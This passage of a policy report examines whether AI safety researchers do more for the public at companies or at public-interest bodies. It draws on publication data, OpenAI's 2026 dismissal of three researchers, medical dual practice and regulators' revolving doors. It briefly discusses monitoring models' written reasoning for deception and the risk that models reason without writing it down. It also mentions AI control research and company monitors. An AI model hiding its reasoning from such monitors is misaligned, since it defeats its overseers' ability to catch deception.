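The i.AI figures became public after a freedom of information request. Someone could ask AISI for similar figures, although it might withhold some on security or privacy grounds.

Even complete figures on departures would miss the researchers who never joined. If an institute offers jobs to ten people and six choose companies instead, those six don't count toward its turnover. Only a count of declined offers would show that the institute tried and failed to hire them.

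## Do company safety teams and returning staff make up for the loss?

Company safety teams make up for part of the loss. They publish influential research on alignment and testing, which anyone can use, but they can't check their own employers independently, and they may not share everything they learn about new models. Some researchers move from companies to public-interest bodies and bring valuable skills, but the known cases are too few and too selective to show how common this is. Much of this evidence is specifically about safety researchers, unlike most of the evidence on pay and output.

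The public may lose little when a researcher leaves a university for a company's safety team. The researcher can keep working on the same problem with the newest models and far more computing power, and former colleagues can build on the results the company publishes. The loss may also be temporary, if the researcher joins a government institute a few years later with knowledge of frontier models that no public body could have taught. This argument weakens if companies avoid topics the public needs or withhold important results, or if the researcher never comes back.

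### What companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. The team used a language model to help classify the papers, and counted 1,178 of 9,439 as safety and reliability research. The universities produced 795 of these and the companies 383.

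Companies wrote about a third of the safety papers in the sample. They also devoted slightly more of their research to safety than the universities did (16% of papers, compared with 12%, after dividing each paper among its authors' employers). The sample leaves out all other universities, government institutes, and nonprofits such as METR, so a third is not the companies' share of the whole field.

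Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Across generative AI, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. The higher citation rate appears to more than offset the fall in output when people leave for industry, since someone who writes 36% as many papers but gets 3.5 times as many citations per paper ends up with more citations in total.

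But those averages compare different people. When Yue compared papers by the same researchers, the citation advantage he found was far too small to make up for the missing papers.

The companies' lead was greatest in alignment and in testing and evaluation, which are both central to preventing AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions. The public therefore recovers more of the loss when an alignment researcher joins a company than when most other researchers do. Universities were much more prominent in research on ethics and bias, such as whether a model makes more mistakes about one group of people than another.

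Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to risks that appear once people use a system. The table shows the results, again grouped by employer. The last column is calculated from the previous two.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
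| Finance | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and related behaviour | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 | 2.1 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| All generative AI papers | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |

A ratio above 2.3 means that companies gave a subject less than their usual share of attention, as they did most clearly with misinformation and medicine. They gave more than their usual share to accuracy, which includes chatbots' tendency to invent facts. Customers complain about this, so companies have a commercial reason to study the problem.

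Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of systems already in use. I think universities deserve nearly the same criticism, since only 6% of their papers covered these subjects, compared with 4% of company papers. Neither group published anything on addiction to chatbots or on the relationships people form with them. So a researcher who turned down a company job would probably not have studied these risks at a university either.

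The keyword search is also rough. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research, and many of the rest presumably describe new uses for AI. The companies' nine medical papers received 1,239 citations, while the universities' 53 received 880, so the number of papers may understate companies' contribution in medicine.

More importantly, the number of papers can't show whether anyone independent has checked a claim. When a company publishes tests of its own model, the public learns something but still has to trust the company. Even an excellent evaluation team at OpenAI can't replace a METR researcher as an independent check. The figures also stop in March 2025, before the agent incidents and much of the hiring of 2026, so the balance of topics may have changed.

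### What company staff may share

A company's papers contain only what it chooses to release. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite press reporting that the company might be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Its staff had also taken on more product work, which would leave them less time to write papers.

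Confidentiality agreements limit what researchers can say outside their papers. In June 2024, a group of former OpenAI researchers called on AI companies to stop using broad agreements that prevent people from speaking out about risks, according to OODA Loop's *How calls for AI safety could wind up helping heavyweights like OpenAI* (2024). Several current employees also signed the appeal anonymously because they feared reprisals. The signatories wrote that companies had only weak obligations to share information about risks with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

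By autumn 2026, companies were giving a few outsiders much closer access. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, describes a deal that gives METR staff "employee-like access" to Anthropic's offices, tools and systems. Anthropic told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories, such as model architecture (a model's internal design), which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. OpenAI tried a similar arrangement with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, though METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings.

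Keeping architecture secret makes commercial sense and might even help safety by slowing the spread of powerful designs, but it also hides information that safety researchers need. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read it for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. If a new architecture let a model reason more without writing it down, researchers would lose some of that warning. OpenAI recently made a change that may have this effect, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. When a news site reported in September that OpenAI's Astra model revealed less of its thinking, the company's chief scientist called the report "confused", but he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor.

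Soon afterwards, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had co-written a 2025 paper urging companies to preserve this written reasoning. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October 2026. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Wall Street Journal's first report, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

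OpenAI says it found that the three fired researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the researchers had violated policies more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI did not identify the information involved in any of these statements.

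All three researchers deny sharing confidential information, and they say OpenAI gave them different reasons:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal for preserving written reasoning with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, after removing company secrets. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it.
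- Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

Hindustan Times adds that OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, a messaging app. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies leaking confidential information to the press.

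The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI's account or the researchers' is correct. If OpenAI is right, the case shows that researchers can lose their jobs for mishandling protected information, as they could at most companies. But even authorised contact with outsiders is risky if the researchers are right, and public-interest bodies will learn much less from people inside. OpenAI's remaining staff have to decide what to say without knowing which account is true.

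Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is not a neutral witness, but caution would be a sensible response to that uncertainty. He wants companies to set clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would help whichever account is true. The three dismissals show why a safety researcher's knowledge may stay inside a company even when outsiders would benefit from it, though three cases at one company don't establish how often confidentiality has this effect.

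### People who move to public-interest bodies

Researchers who leave a company can take their skills with them, though not its secrets. In August 2026, Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He enjoyed his work at DeepMind but left because he thought the danger from AI was so high, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). At METR he plans to study how training makes models misaligned and whether current safeguards are good enough. METR is small and short of excellent recruits, so even one experienced hire matters.

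Geoffrey Irving, who came to AISI from DeepMind, is another example. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that within days of his arrival, officials asked him to help word the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies, so that the technical details would be right. Someone without his background might have managed it, but the government had no time to train anyone.

Irving has since left AISI for family reasons, to move back to California and start a nonprofit for alignment research. He planned to keep advising the institute. The earlier table of departures from AISI and CAISI didn't list where he went. With his destination known, at most three of the seven people named in it (43%) could have left for companies, down from four.

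Other people leave companies to start new public-interest work. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, heads AVERI, an AI auditing body launched in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI has published a framework, with 47 co-authors, for auditing frontier models. AVERI also endorsed an Illinois bill, now law, that will require large developers to commission independent audits starting in 2028. If Brundage's knowledge of OpenAI helped him design better audits, the public may have gained more from his time there than it lost.

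These cases show that company experience can reach public-interest bodies, but not what share of company researchers return. Four such moves in a year would be 4% of company safety researchers if there were 100 of them, and 0.4% if there were 1,000. Reporters also have little reason to write about a researcher who stays at a company. And 2026 was an unusual year, with rogue agents and the risk of human extinction in the news when Bilal Chughtai announced his resignation from DeepMind's safety team, two days after Engels announced his, according to DNA India (2026). He said he would help more people work on reducing catastrophic risks but did not name his new employer.

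Irving had never worked in government before AISI, so his move does not show that people who leave public bodies return. Measuring how often they return requires following everyone who left. Akcigit and colleagues did this for AI researchers in general and found that most stayed in industry. Nobody knows whether safety researchers return more often, but it is plausible because many say they chose their field out of concern for the public.

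Even a genuine return may add less than it seems. When Engels, a safety researcher, left DeepMind for METR, DeepMind might have replaced him with someone from a university. If so, METR would still have gained an experienced colleague, but public-interest bodies as a group would have the same number of researchers as before.

Donations from company staff could also make up for some of the loss by funding new posts. METR turns such donations down, though other organizations may have different rules. A gift of $200,000 a year could pay one researcher's salary, but it makes up for a departure only if the recipient can hire someone equally good. An organization with money but few suitable applicants benefits more from a researcher's return than from a donation.

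### Where does one more researcher matter most?

Irving used to believe most of the safety research he cared about fit better inside companies, because they had more computing power and deeper access to frontier models. He now calls this "a bad take". He still thinks some work is easiest at a company, such as experiments that need the largest training runs or full access to a model's internal workings. But he believes people at companies easily start to see this work as the only work that matters, partly through groupthink, and so neglect other approaches that might succeed.

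In the summer of 2026, Irving argued that many safety researchers at companies should move to governments or nonprofits. His main reason was diminishing returns, because a company with a large safety team can partly cover for someone who leaves, while a government institute may have few people who can do the same job. Government researchers can also advise ministers directly, and foreign governments sometimes listen to another government when they would ignore a nonprofit. Irving accepts that it would probably be bad if everyone left the companies at once, and his argument applies only to the next person to move.

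The argument is most persuasive for senior posts that only one person can hold. Without a chief scientist, AISI has nobody responsible for connecting its research across teams, whereas a company with ten equally senior researchers would just be adding an eleventh by hiring the same person. Irving has a stake, since he was recruiting for AISI and starting a nonprofit, but he has also worked in both government and industry, which few people in the debate have done.

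People who favour company work can argue that company researchers influence AI systems more directly. When AISI began its research on AI control, no developer had the relevant safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have since installed monitors, according to *Reflections on AISI*. Outside research may have encouraged this, but company employees had to build and run the monitors. The argument also fits Anca Dragan's stated reason for joining DeepMind, which was its data and computing power.

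Company researchers may also be harder to replace than Irving supposes. One commenter quoted by thezvi credited the three dismissed OpenAI researchers with central roles in the company's biggest safety developments of recent months, including METR's investigation. She was sympathetic to them and may have exaggerated, but if she was even half right, OpenAI's safety work depended on a few people despite the company's size. The dismissals also reveal a weakness in the reply, because Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive but lost that influence when he lost his job.

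Whether a researcher does more for safety at a company depends on the size of each team and on how much more effective the company makes that person. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the value of a team's research grows with the square root of its size, so that each new person adds less than the one before. One more person then adds about twice as much to a public-interest team of 25 as to a company team of 100. The company job is better for safety overall only if the company's resources and the chance to influence its decisions make that person more than twice as effective. If the company's team had 400 people, the person would have to be more than four times as effective.

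Nobody has measured the diminishing returns or the advantage of working at a company, and the advantage surely depends on the task. It could be enormous for someone who studies how the largest training runs make models deceptive, because a public-interest body may be unable to run the experiment. Working at a company is a disadvantage for someone who judges whether that company's model is safe to release, because the public can't treat the judgement as independent. The same researcher could be more useful at a company for the first task and at AISI or METR for the second.

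## What does medicine show about staff who work in both sectors?

Many doctors hold a public post and also treat private patients, which health-policy researchers call dual practice. Doctors who do a moderate amount of private work seem to work about as many hours in their public hospital as colleagues who do none, but those who earn a large share of their income privately seem to work fewer hours there. A ban on private work would probably push some able doctors out of public posts, although the evidence for this is mostly theory and doctors' own predictions. None of this research covers AI researchers, so it can only suggest how working in both sectors might affect public-interest safety research.

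### How common is dual practice?

In Britain, 63% of public hospital consultants and specialists also had a private practice, and in Spain 20% of public doctors had a second job. *Negotiating markets for health* (Russo, McPake and colleagues, 2013) cites both figures from earlier studies, so they are well over a decade old. Russo and colleagues also ran a survey in the capitals of Cape Verde, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. The table adds figures for richer countries from González and Macho-Stadler's *A Theoretical Approach to Dual Practice Regulations in the Health Sector* (2013) and one for Indonesia from Alpaslan, Lim and Song's *Growth and welfare in mixed health system financing with physician dual practice* (2020).

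| Doctors | In dual practice | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, senior hospital specialists | Almost 100% | Cited in 2013 | González and Macho-Stadler |
| Ireland, state hospital doctors | Over 90% had the right to practise privately | Cited in 2013 | González and Macho-Stadler |
| Australia, public doctors | 79% | Cited in 2013 | González and Macho-Stadler |
| Britain, public hospital consultants and specialists | 63% | Cited in 2013 | Russo and colleagues |
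| Three African capitals, all doctors | 55% | 2012 | Russo and colleagues |
| Indonesia, public community doctors | At least 50% | 2016 | Alpaslan and colleagues |
| New Zealand, public doctors | 43% | Cited in 2013 | González and Macho-Stadler |
| Spain, public doctors | 20% | Cited in 2013 | Russo and colleagues |

By comparison, 11.5% of academic AI researchers in the United States had a second job outside academia in 2017–2021.

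These studies don't all count the same thing as private practice. In Bissau, for example, most private practice takes place inside public hospitals, where doctors illegally charge patients extra fees. That has little in common with a British surgeon's Friday work at a private clinic.

### How private work can help or hurt

Doctors who work in both sectors may spend hours on private patients that public patients would otherwise get. They can also stay for the whole public shift but put in less effort, which is harder for an employer to notice. *Dual practice in the health sector* (Ferrinho, Van Lerberghe and colleagues, 2004) reports that 65% of doctors in one survey in Costa Rica felt that physicians were absent without good reason or often saw private patients on public time. A survey like this can't show how much of the absence was due to private work.

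A doctor who works in both sectors can also charge more for private treatment when the public queue is long, because patients pay partly to avoid waiting. In the model from *Saving the public from the private?*, the doctor shifts waiting onto public patients for this reason. Ferrinho and colleagues point out that clinicians with two jobs compete with themselves for patients, which also gives them a motive to let the quality of public care fall.

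Private work could also benefit public patients. A doctor may work harder at the public hospital to build a reputation that attracts private patients, and patients who pay for private care shorten the public queue.

Governments allow dual practice mainly because it helps them keep doctors. Private income tops up a doctor's public salary, so a hospital can retain the doctor for less. However, Ferrinho and colleagues argue that professionals who take private work become more valuable to private employers over time, until they are ready to leave public service altogether. A second job may therefore delay a doctor's exit or lead to it, as a company post may for a professor.

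### Which rule keeps the best doctors?

González and Macho-Stadler built a model to compare banning doctors from working in both sectors, limiting their private work, and paying them to work only in the public sector. In the model, the public employer pays every doctor the same salary, while private practice pays more to more able doctors. Each doctor chooses a public post, private practice or both, depending on which is worth most to them. Private work is harder on top of a full public week, so doctors with both jobs gain half as much from private practice as they would if it were their only job.

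The table shows what three invented doctors would do if the public salary were 100. The value of private work is what remains after subtracting the effort it takes.

| Doctor | Public post only | Private practice only | Both | Choice if both are allowed | Choice under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least able | 100 | 80 | 140 | Both | Public |
| Middle | 100 | 150 | 175 | Both | Private |
| Most able | 100 | 250 | 225 | Private | Private |

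If the employer allows both jobs, it keeps two doctors, but they divide their attention between public and private work. If it bans private work, it gets the least able doctor's full attention but loses the middle one. In general, if private work is allowed, doctors stay in public posts as long as full-time private practice is worth no more than twice the public salary. Under a ban, they stay only if it is worth no more than the public salary. The doctors who leave because of a ban are therefore always more able than those who stay.

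Paying doctors to give up private work has a similar weakness. A bonus of 50 would bring public-only pay to 150. The least able doctor would accept, since both jobs together are worth only 140 to them, but the middle doctor, who values them at 175, would refuse.

In the model, limits on hours also work better than limits on earnings. An earnings cap mainly restricts the most able doctors, who earn the most per hour, while a less able doctor can spend many hours in private practice without reaching it. *Dual practice done right* (2026), published by an advocacy group, describes current rules that limit private work to 20% of a doctor's weekly public hospital hours. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) used to cap full-time consultants' private earnings at 10% of their gross income, but consultants could avoid the cap by switching to a part-time contract and giving up an eleventh of their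 salary.

British consultants' private income still averaged 26% of their NHS income in 2003/04, according to a study cited in Johannessen and Hagen's *Physicians’ engagement in dual practices and the effects on labor supply* (2014). Consultants on part-time contracts could earn as much as they liked and may have pulled up the average, so the figure doesn't prove that doctors broke the rule limiting private earnings.

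The best policy depends on how much the quality of care varies from doctor to doctor. In the model's version for rich countries, advanced technology and standard protocols make doctors nearly interchangeable. The best policy is then to do nothing if private work does little harm to public hospitals, and to limit private hours if it does a lot. A ban is never best, because doctors with private income will stay in public jobs for a lower salary.

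Even if the employer had to choose between a ban and no rule at all, the model's formulas imply that a ban would be worthwhile only if private work reduced dual practitioners' public output by more than about 27%. At that point, the employer would have to pay salaries about 82% higher than without the ban and would still have about 9% fewer doctors.

In the model's version for poorer countries, care depends heavily on each doctor's ability. If private practice is attractive enough, the employer should not restrict dual practice, however much it reduces output. AI safety research resembles this version more than the rich-country one, because results depend heavily on who does the research and companies are very attractive employers. Taken literally, the model implies that public-interest bodies should not restrict second posts at all.

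That advice depends on the assumption that everyone gets the same salary. Under a ban, the employer can keep its ablest doctors only by paying everyone what those doctors could earn privately. If private practice is lucrative, the total salary bill exceeds the value of the doctors' work. If the employer could instead pay each doctor just enough to stay, the same formulas imply that it could afford to keep all of them under a ban. AISI pays its senior technical staff about twice as much as its junior technical staff, so this constraint applies to it only partly. The model also measures only how much public work people do, so it doesn't account for a researcher's loss of independence.

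### Do dual practitioners work fewer public hours?

For a long time, there was very little evidence about the effects of health workers holding jobs in both sectors. In *Implications of Dual Practice among Health Workers*, Moghri, Rashidian and colleagues (2017) searched studies published between February 1990 and May 2014 for trials, before-and-after studies with a comparison group, and studies that tracked an outcome repeatedly before and after a change. They screened 3,242 records and found none that qualified. Of the 19 most relevant studies, nine were theoretical models, six were reviews and only four analysed data.

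Useful data may exist despite the lack of qualifying studies, because the criteria excluded large comparisons such as Johannessen and Hagen's. They also excluded natural experiments, which use an accident of law or timing to separate the effect of a job from the kind of person who takes it.

A 1997 regulation in Indonesia required health professionals to complete three years of public service after graduating before they could apply for a licence to practise privately. In *Impact of private practice of public health workers on public health provision*, González, Montes-Rojas and Pal (2025) used this threshold to study how private practice affected the public work of doctors who ran public primary-care clinics. Private practice caused these doctors to work significantly fewer hours a week in their public jobs but to see significantly more public patients. Both effects were stronger when the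 private practice was away from the public clinic.

These doctors must have spent less public-sector time on each patient. They may have become more efficient, or they may have rushed and given worse care. The same uncertainty would apply to a professor with a company post who wrote more papers in fewer university hours.

The largest study of hours comes from Norway, which did not restrict dual practice. Johannessen and Hagen linked the payroll records of 12,399 public hospital doctors to income records for 2001 to 2009. Over that period, the share in dual practice fell from 35% to 25% among men and from 18% to 14% among women.

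Doctors with private work typically worked 44.1 hours a week at the public hospital, compared with 44.2 for those without. After adjusting for factors such as age, family, hospital and specialty, Johannessen and Hagen estimated that those with private work spent about eight minutes less a week there, a difference that could be due to chance.

The exceptions were eye specialists and ear, nose and throat specialists. In those two fields, dual practitioners worked three to five fewer hours a week in the public sector, or roughly 7% to 11% of a normal week. They also earned 35% to 45% of their income from private work, compared with less than 20% in the other specialties. Johannessen and Hagen think this is because the government had funded private services in the two fields unusually generously to shorten waiting lists.

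Despite its size, this study is weaker evidence of cause than the Indonesian one because it compares different people. Doctors with the energy for a second job might have worked more overtime at the public hospital without it. In that case, the hospital would be losing hours even if these doctors worked as many as their colleagues. But there was no matching rise in public hours as dual practice fell over the nine years, as one might expect if private work had been displacing them. The study also relies on payroll records, which show the hours a hospital planned and paid for and wouldn't reveal whether a doctor left early.

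A British study that Moghri and colleagues summarise found that surgeons on the part-time contract, who could do unlimited private work, had higher activity rates than full-timers. The contract may have increased their activity, but it is at least as likely that surgeons who were already busier chose it.

Some private hours come out of doctors' free time. *Why do some physicians in Portuguese-speaking African countries work exclusively* reports a survey covering the same three African capitals, in which the median working week was 62 hours for dual practitioners and 56 for doctors with only public jobs. If a typical dual practitioner did more than six hours of private work a week, they probably did less public work than doctors with only public jobs.

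The exceptions in Norway, eye and ear specialists, may be a better guide to AI researchers than the average doctor. American academics with a second job earned about 40% of their income from it, according to the rough payroll estimate. That is close to the share for the eye and ear specialists and far above the share for other doctors. If the relationship between private income and public hours carries over, universities can expect dual affiliation to reduce the hours researchers work for them.

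### Keeping doctors in Tigray

In 2010, the government of Tigray, a region in northern Ethiopia, endorsed private work by public doctors as a way to keep them in public hospitals. *Public-on-private dual practice among physicians in public hospitals* (Abera, Alemayehu and Henry, 2017) reports a 2011 survey of all 31 doctors in six of the region's hospitals. It also draws on a survey of 449 patients and discussions with hospital managers. The doctors' public salaries averaged $147 a month, and 28 of the 31 also did private work. Sixteen owned private clinics, where they spent an average of just over four hours a day.

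Twelve of the 16 specialists said they would leave the public sector if the government banned private work, two said they would stay, and two were unsure. The managers were so sure specialists would leave that most of them treated a ban as equivalent to having no specialists. If 75% of the specialists really would have left, the break-even rule for second posts would favour allowing private work by anyone who kept more than a quarter of their time for the hospital.

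But these people were saying what they intended to do, and their income depended on the answer. Few of the general practitioners owned clinics, so they had less to lose, and most of those in dual practice said they didn't know what they would do.

The number of public doctors in Tigray grew from 77 in 2010 to 153 in 2015, but this is weak evidence that allowing private work succeeded. Abera and colleagues give two dates for the policy's official introduction, 1993 and 2010. If 1993 is right, the policy was already in force when the number fell from 84 to 77 between 2006 and 2010, so something else must have caused the later growth. Ethiopia also requires new doctors to work in a public facility for several years before they receive their licence, so a larger graduating class would raise the number whatever the policy on private work.

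The survey also found signs of the behaviour critics fear. Thirteen doctors listed leaving work early as an effect of dual practice, and eight listed arriving late. Of the 449 patients, 91 had come to the hospital from a private clinic owned by a doctor who also worked in the public sector. All 91 said a public hospital had first refused them a service, such as a scan or a bed, and had provided it only after the private clinic referred them back.

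Theory predicts this pattern if doctors ration public care to win private business. One doctor admitted to promoting himself in the public hospital to divert patients to his own clinic. On average, fewer than half of the beds in the region's public hospitals were occupied, so a general shortage of beds doesn't explain the refusals. Still, only 18 of the 91 said health workers had sent them to the private clinic, while most had gone on their own or their family's initiative. Missing equipment or poor management could explain some of the refusals.

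There is little evidence on what happens after a ban on dual practice. González and Macho-Stadler cite accounts of doctors leaving public practice in South Africa and India, and *Specialists’ Dual Practice within Public Hospital Setting* calls bans highly ineffective. But *Implications of dual practice for universal health coverage* reports that no research had evaluated the alternative ways of regulating dual practice. Bans may plausibly drive doctors out of public practice, but reviews repeat this claim more confidently than the evidence allows. Bans on consulting by government scientists are a more direct test of how research staff respond.

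### Paying doctors to stay

Several Spanish regions offered bonuses to doctors who worked only in the public sector. *Pushing Back Against Private Practice*, a working paper by Gruber, Mas and colleagues (2025), found that the bonuses backfired. More doctors chose to work only in the public sector, as the regions had intended, but hours of work fell significantly. Some regions later added bonuses for doctors who worked in both sectors to offset the first ones, but these had little effect.

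Doctors who received a bonus may have needed less extra income and so worked fewer additional hours. Similarly, if a university paid researchers to give up company work, they might give it up without doing any more research.

Norway instead raised hospital doctors' pay for extended hours and overtime in 1996. A study cited by Johannessen and Hagen found that doctors responded by working more in public hospitals and less outside them. In Johannessen and Hagen's own data, however, doctors with higher pay for extended hours were less likely to take private work but did not work more public hours. Paying for time makes more sense than paying for exclusivity if the employer is short of staff time, but it is difficult to apply to research, where hours are hard to verify.

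Other governments allow private work inside public hospitals. Since 2007, some specialists in Malaysia's public hospitals have been able to treat fee-paying patients there outside normal hours. *Cost volume profit analysis for full paying patient services in Malaysia* (Mohd Fadzil, Wan Puteh and colleagues, 2023) says the scheme has improved retention, but doesn't estimate how many specialists would otherwise have left. At two hospitals, the scheme's revenue was 16% to 52% below estimated costs in 2014–2016, so the public may have been subsidising private care. A university that lets staff do company projects in its laboratories could likewise end up subsidising the companies if it undercharges for equipment and support.

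Doctors also leave for reasons other than money. *Factors influencing physicians' choice of workplace* (El Koussa, Atun and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 19 articles and found that career prospects, equipment, workload and autonomy mattered too. In one study it covers, again from Cape Verde, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique, doctors who worked only in private practice did not earn significantly more than dual practitioners, and valued their independence and flexible hours. In Tigray, 20 of the 31 doctors recommended improving working conditions in public hospitals to retain staff. AI researchers who leave for better computers have a similar complaint, and neither a bonus nor permission to take a second job would improve the equipment at their public post.

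### How far does the comparison hold for AI safety?

Doctors and AI safety researchers both have scarce skills, can earn more in the private sector, and can't work two jobs at the same time. Medicine is therefore a reasonable guide to how second jobs affect working time, but hospitals schedule clinics and operations, so other staff notice if a doctor doesn't turn up. Professors mostly decide for themselves when to do research, and can spend a day on a company project without anyone having to cancel anything. The small average effect in Norway may therefore understate the effect at universities.

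The public also loses different things when doctors and researchers move time to the private sector. Treatment mainly benefits the patient who receives it. If a doctor moves an hour from a public hospital to a private clinic, a patient who can pay gets the care and a public patient may wait longer. A published research finding can benefit everyone, so if a researcher moves an hour to a company, the public's loss depends on whether the company publishes the result. The right to publish can matter more than the hours a researcher keeps for the university, and doctors' contracts have no real counterpart to it.

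Governments also have more power over doctors than over AI researchers. Indonesia could delay private practice because doctors needed a licence, and Ethiopia can withhold a licence until a doctor has completed public service. Nobody needs a licence to do AI research at a company, so a university that bans second jobs can't stop its staff from leaving to work for a company.

The greatest difference from medicine is that the public may ask a safety researcher with a company job to judge that company's models, whereas a surgeon at a public hospital doesn't normally inspect the private clinic where they also work.

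Ferrinho and colleagues argue that second jobs create less conflict for health managers than for clinicians, because managers don't compete with themselves for patients. In AI safety, managers may have the greater conflict. A junior researcher who writes software for a company two days a week has little power to help it in their public post, whereas the head of an evaluation team can decide which models to test and which results to publish. Even an accurate timesheet would not show this influence.

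## What do regulators and patent offices show about staff who expect industry jobs?

Public employees who expect to work in industry sometimes favour their likely employers and sometimes do their public jobs better. American patent examiners grant more patents to the law firms that later hire them. Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, seem, if anything, to be tougher before leaving for firms that defend companies against it. None of the studies below covered AI evaluators, but they suggest that the prospect of a private job can affect people's public work years before they take it.

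### Two predictions

Critics of the revolving door expect officials to be lenient with companies they would like to work for, while its defenders expect them to work harder, because a good record in public service is the best way to impress a private employer. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) call these the "rent-seeking" and "human capital" hypotheses.

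In an economic model that Che published in 1995, the prospect of an industry job can improve or weaken regulation. Officials can spend their time improving at regulation or getting to know the agency's decision-makers. If private employers want expertise, officials acquire it, and the public benefits while they stay at the agency. If employers want someone who can influence the agency, officials spend their time on contacts or go easy on companies as a favour.

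In another version of the model, officials learn nothing useful on the job, but employers can't observe ability directly, so they judge candidates by their enforcement records. The most able officials then leave, but the agency still does better by allowing them to, because the chance of a private job makes all officials try harder beforehand.

Leniency doesn't require a corrupt bargain. An official may simply avoid annoying someone they will soon ask for a job.

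### Lawyers at the SEC

deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting, filed between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31% of the lawyers had joined private law firms, 11% had gone to other employers and 58% were still at the SEC. The study used three signs of toughness: the damages the SEC collected, whether it referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether it charged the company's chief executive personally. Winning would have been a poor measure, because 93% of the cases ended in a settlement.

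In cases with damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms obtained more money than their colleagues. Their cases were about as likely as their colleagues' to involve criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. deHaan and colleagues scored each firm by how many cases in the sample it had defended. A one-unit rise in the score, the difference between the 50th and 75th percentiles, was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

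Better lawyers may both win more and get better offers. deHaan and colleagues reply that the SEC benefits from tough cases either way, and that talent alone should have made all the departing lawyers look tougher, not just those who joined specialist firms. They also adjusted for experience at the SEC and for an Ivy League law degree, a crude measure of talent. But specialist firms may just be better than other firms at spotting good SEC lawyers, in which case the results would show whom the firms hired, not whether the prospect of a job made anyone work harder.

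A lawyer might also favour a company by never bringing a case against it. The SEC doesn't release data on companies that it investigated but did not charge, so deHaan and colleagues looked at cases with a lot of press coverage, which the SEC would find hard to drop. If departing lawyers normally did favours by dropping cases, they would have had to bring weaker charges in these cases instead. The study found no sign of this, but the test assumes that publicity stops lawyers from dropping cases.

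The 2015 published version of *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* reports some signs of leniency, as exceptions to the general pattern, among lawyers based in Washington and in cases where the defence firm employed more former SEC lawyers. Contacts are probably worth more in those settings.

Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, examined the study's measures of career incentives and oversight quality, and found the study too limited to support meaningful conclusions. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive. The study Hayes discussed is still decent evidence against the claim that lawyers on their way to industry are generally more lenient once a case is in court. It can't show that the revolving door is harmless, and there can be serious exceptions to an average.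 The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has named several, including the SEC's handling of Allen Stanford's Ponzi scheme.

### Patent examiners

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, provides the strongest evidence of favouritism. It covers about 1.02 million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office, of which 63% led to a patent. Examiners who later became private patent practitioners had handled 7% of the applications. Nearly all of these examiners joined law firms, which file applications for inventors. Examiners typically earn $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while patent attorneys can start on as much as $160,000.

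Tabakovic and Wollmann describe an examiner's decision with a simple equation:

*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*

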